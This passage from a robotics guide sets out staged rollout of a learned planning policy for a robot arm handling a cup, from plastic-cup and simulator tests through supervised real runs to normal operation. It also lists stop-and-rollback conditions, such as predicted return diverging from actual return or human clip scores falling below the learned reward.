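3. **A safe substitute.** The arm runs the plans with a plastic cup at low speed, or in a separate simulator. The team carries out all four checks, including the swap test on the plans with the largest gaps.
4. **Supervised real runs.** The arm uses the real cup, short plans and a limited search, while an operator holds a stop button. The previous policy runs under the same conditions for comparison.
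5. **Gradual expansion.** The team increases the speed, the planning horizon or the amount of search, one at a time, and repeats the relevant checks after each change.
6. **Normal operation.** The controller keeps recording prediction errors, and people regularly judge a random sample of real clips.

The team should stop and return to the last policy that passed if any of the following happens:

- The arm exceeds a force or position limit, or the operator has to intervene to prevent damage.
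- The actual return falls while the predicted return keeps rising.
- The prediction error along planned movements becomes larger than the available clearance.
- The new policy does worse than the previous one although the models rank it higher.
- People repeatedly give real clips much lower scores than r̂ does.
- Large errors occur where the ensemble's networks agree.

The failed runs are valuable training data because they show where the planner found an error. The swap test helps the team decide whether to add them as transitions, as clips for labelling, or both. After the dynamics model changes, the team starts again at the first stage. If only r̂ has changed, the team can keep the dynamics results from the recordings, but it has to test r̂ again and repeat the later stages. The new reward may lead the planner to movements that the earlier tests did not cover.
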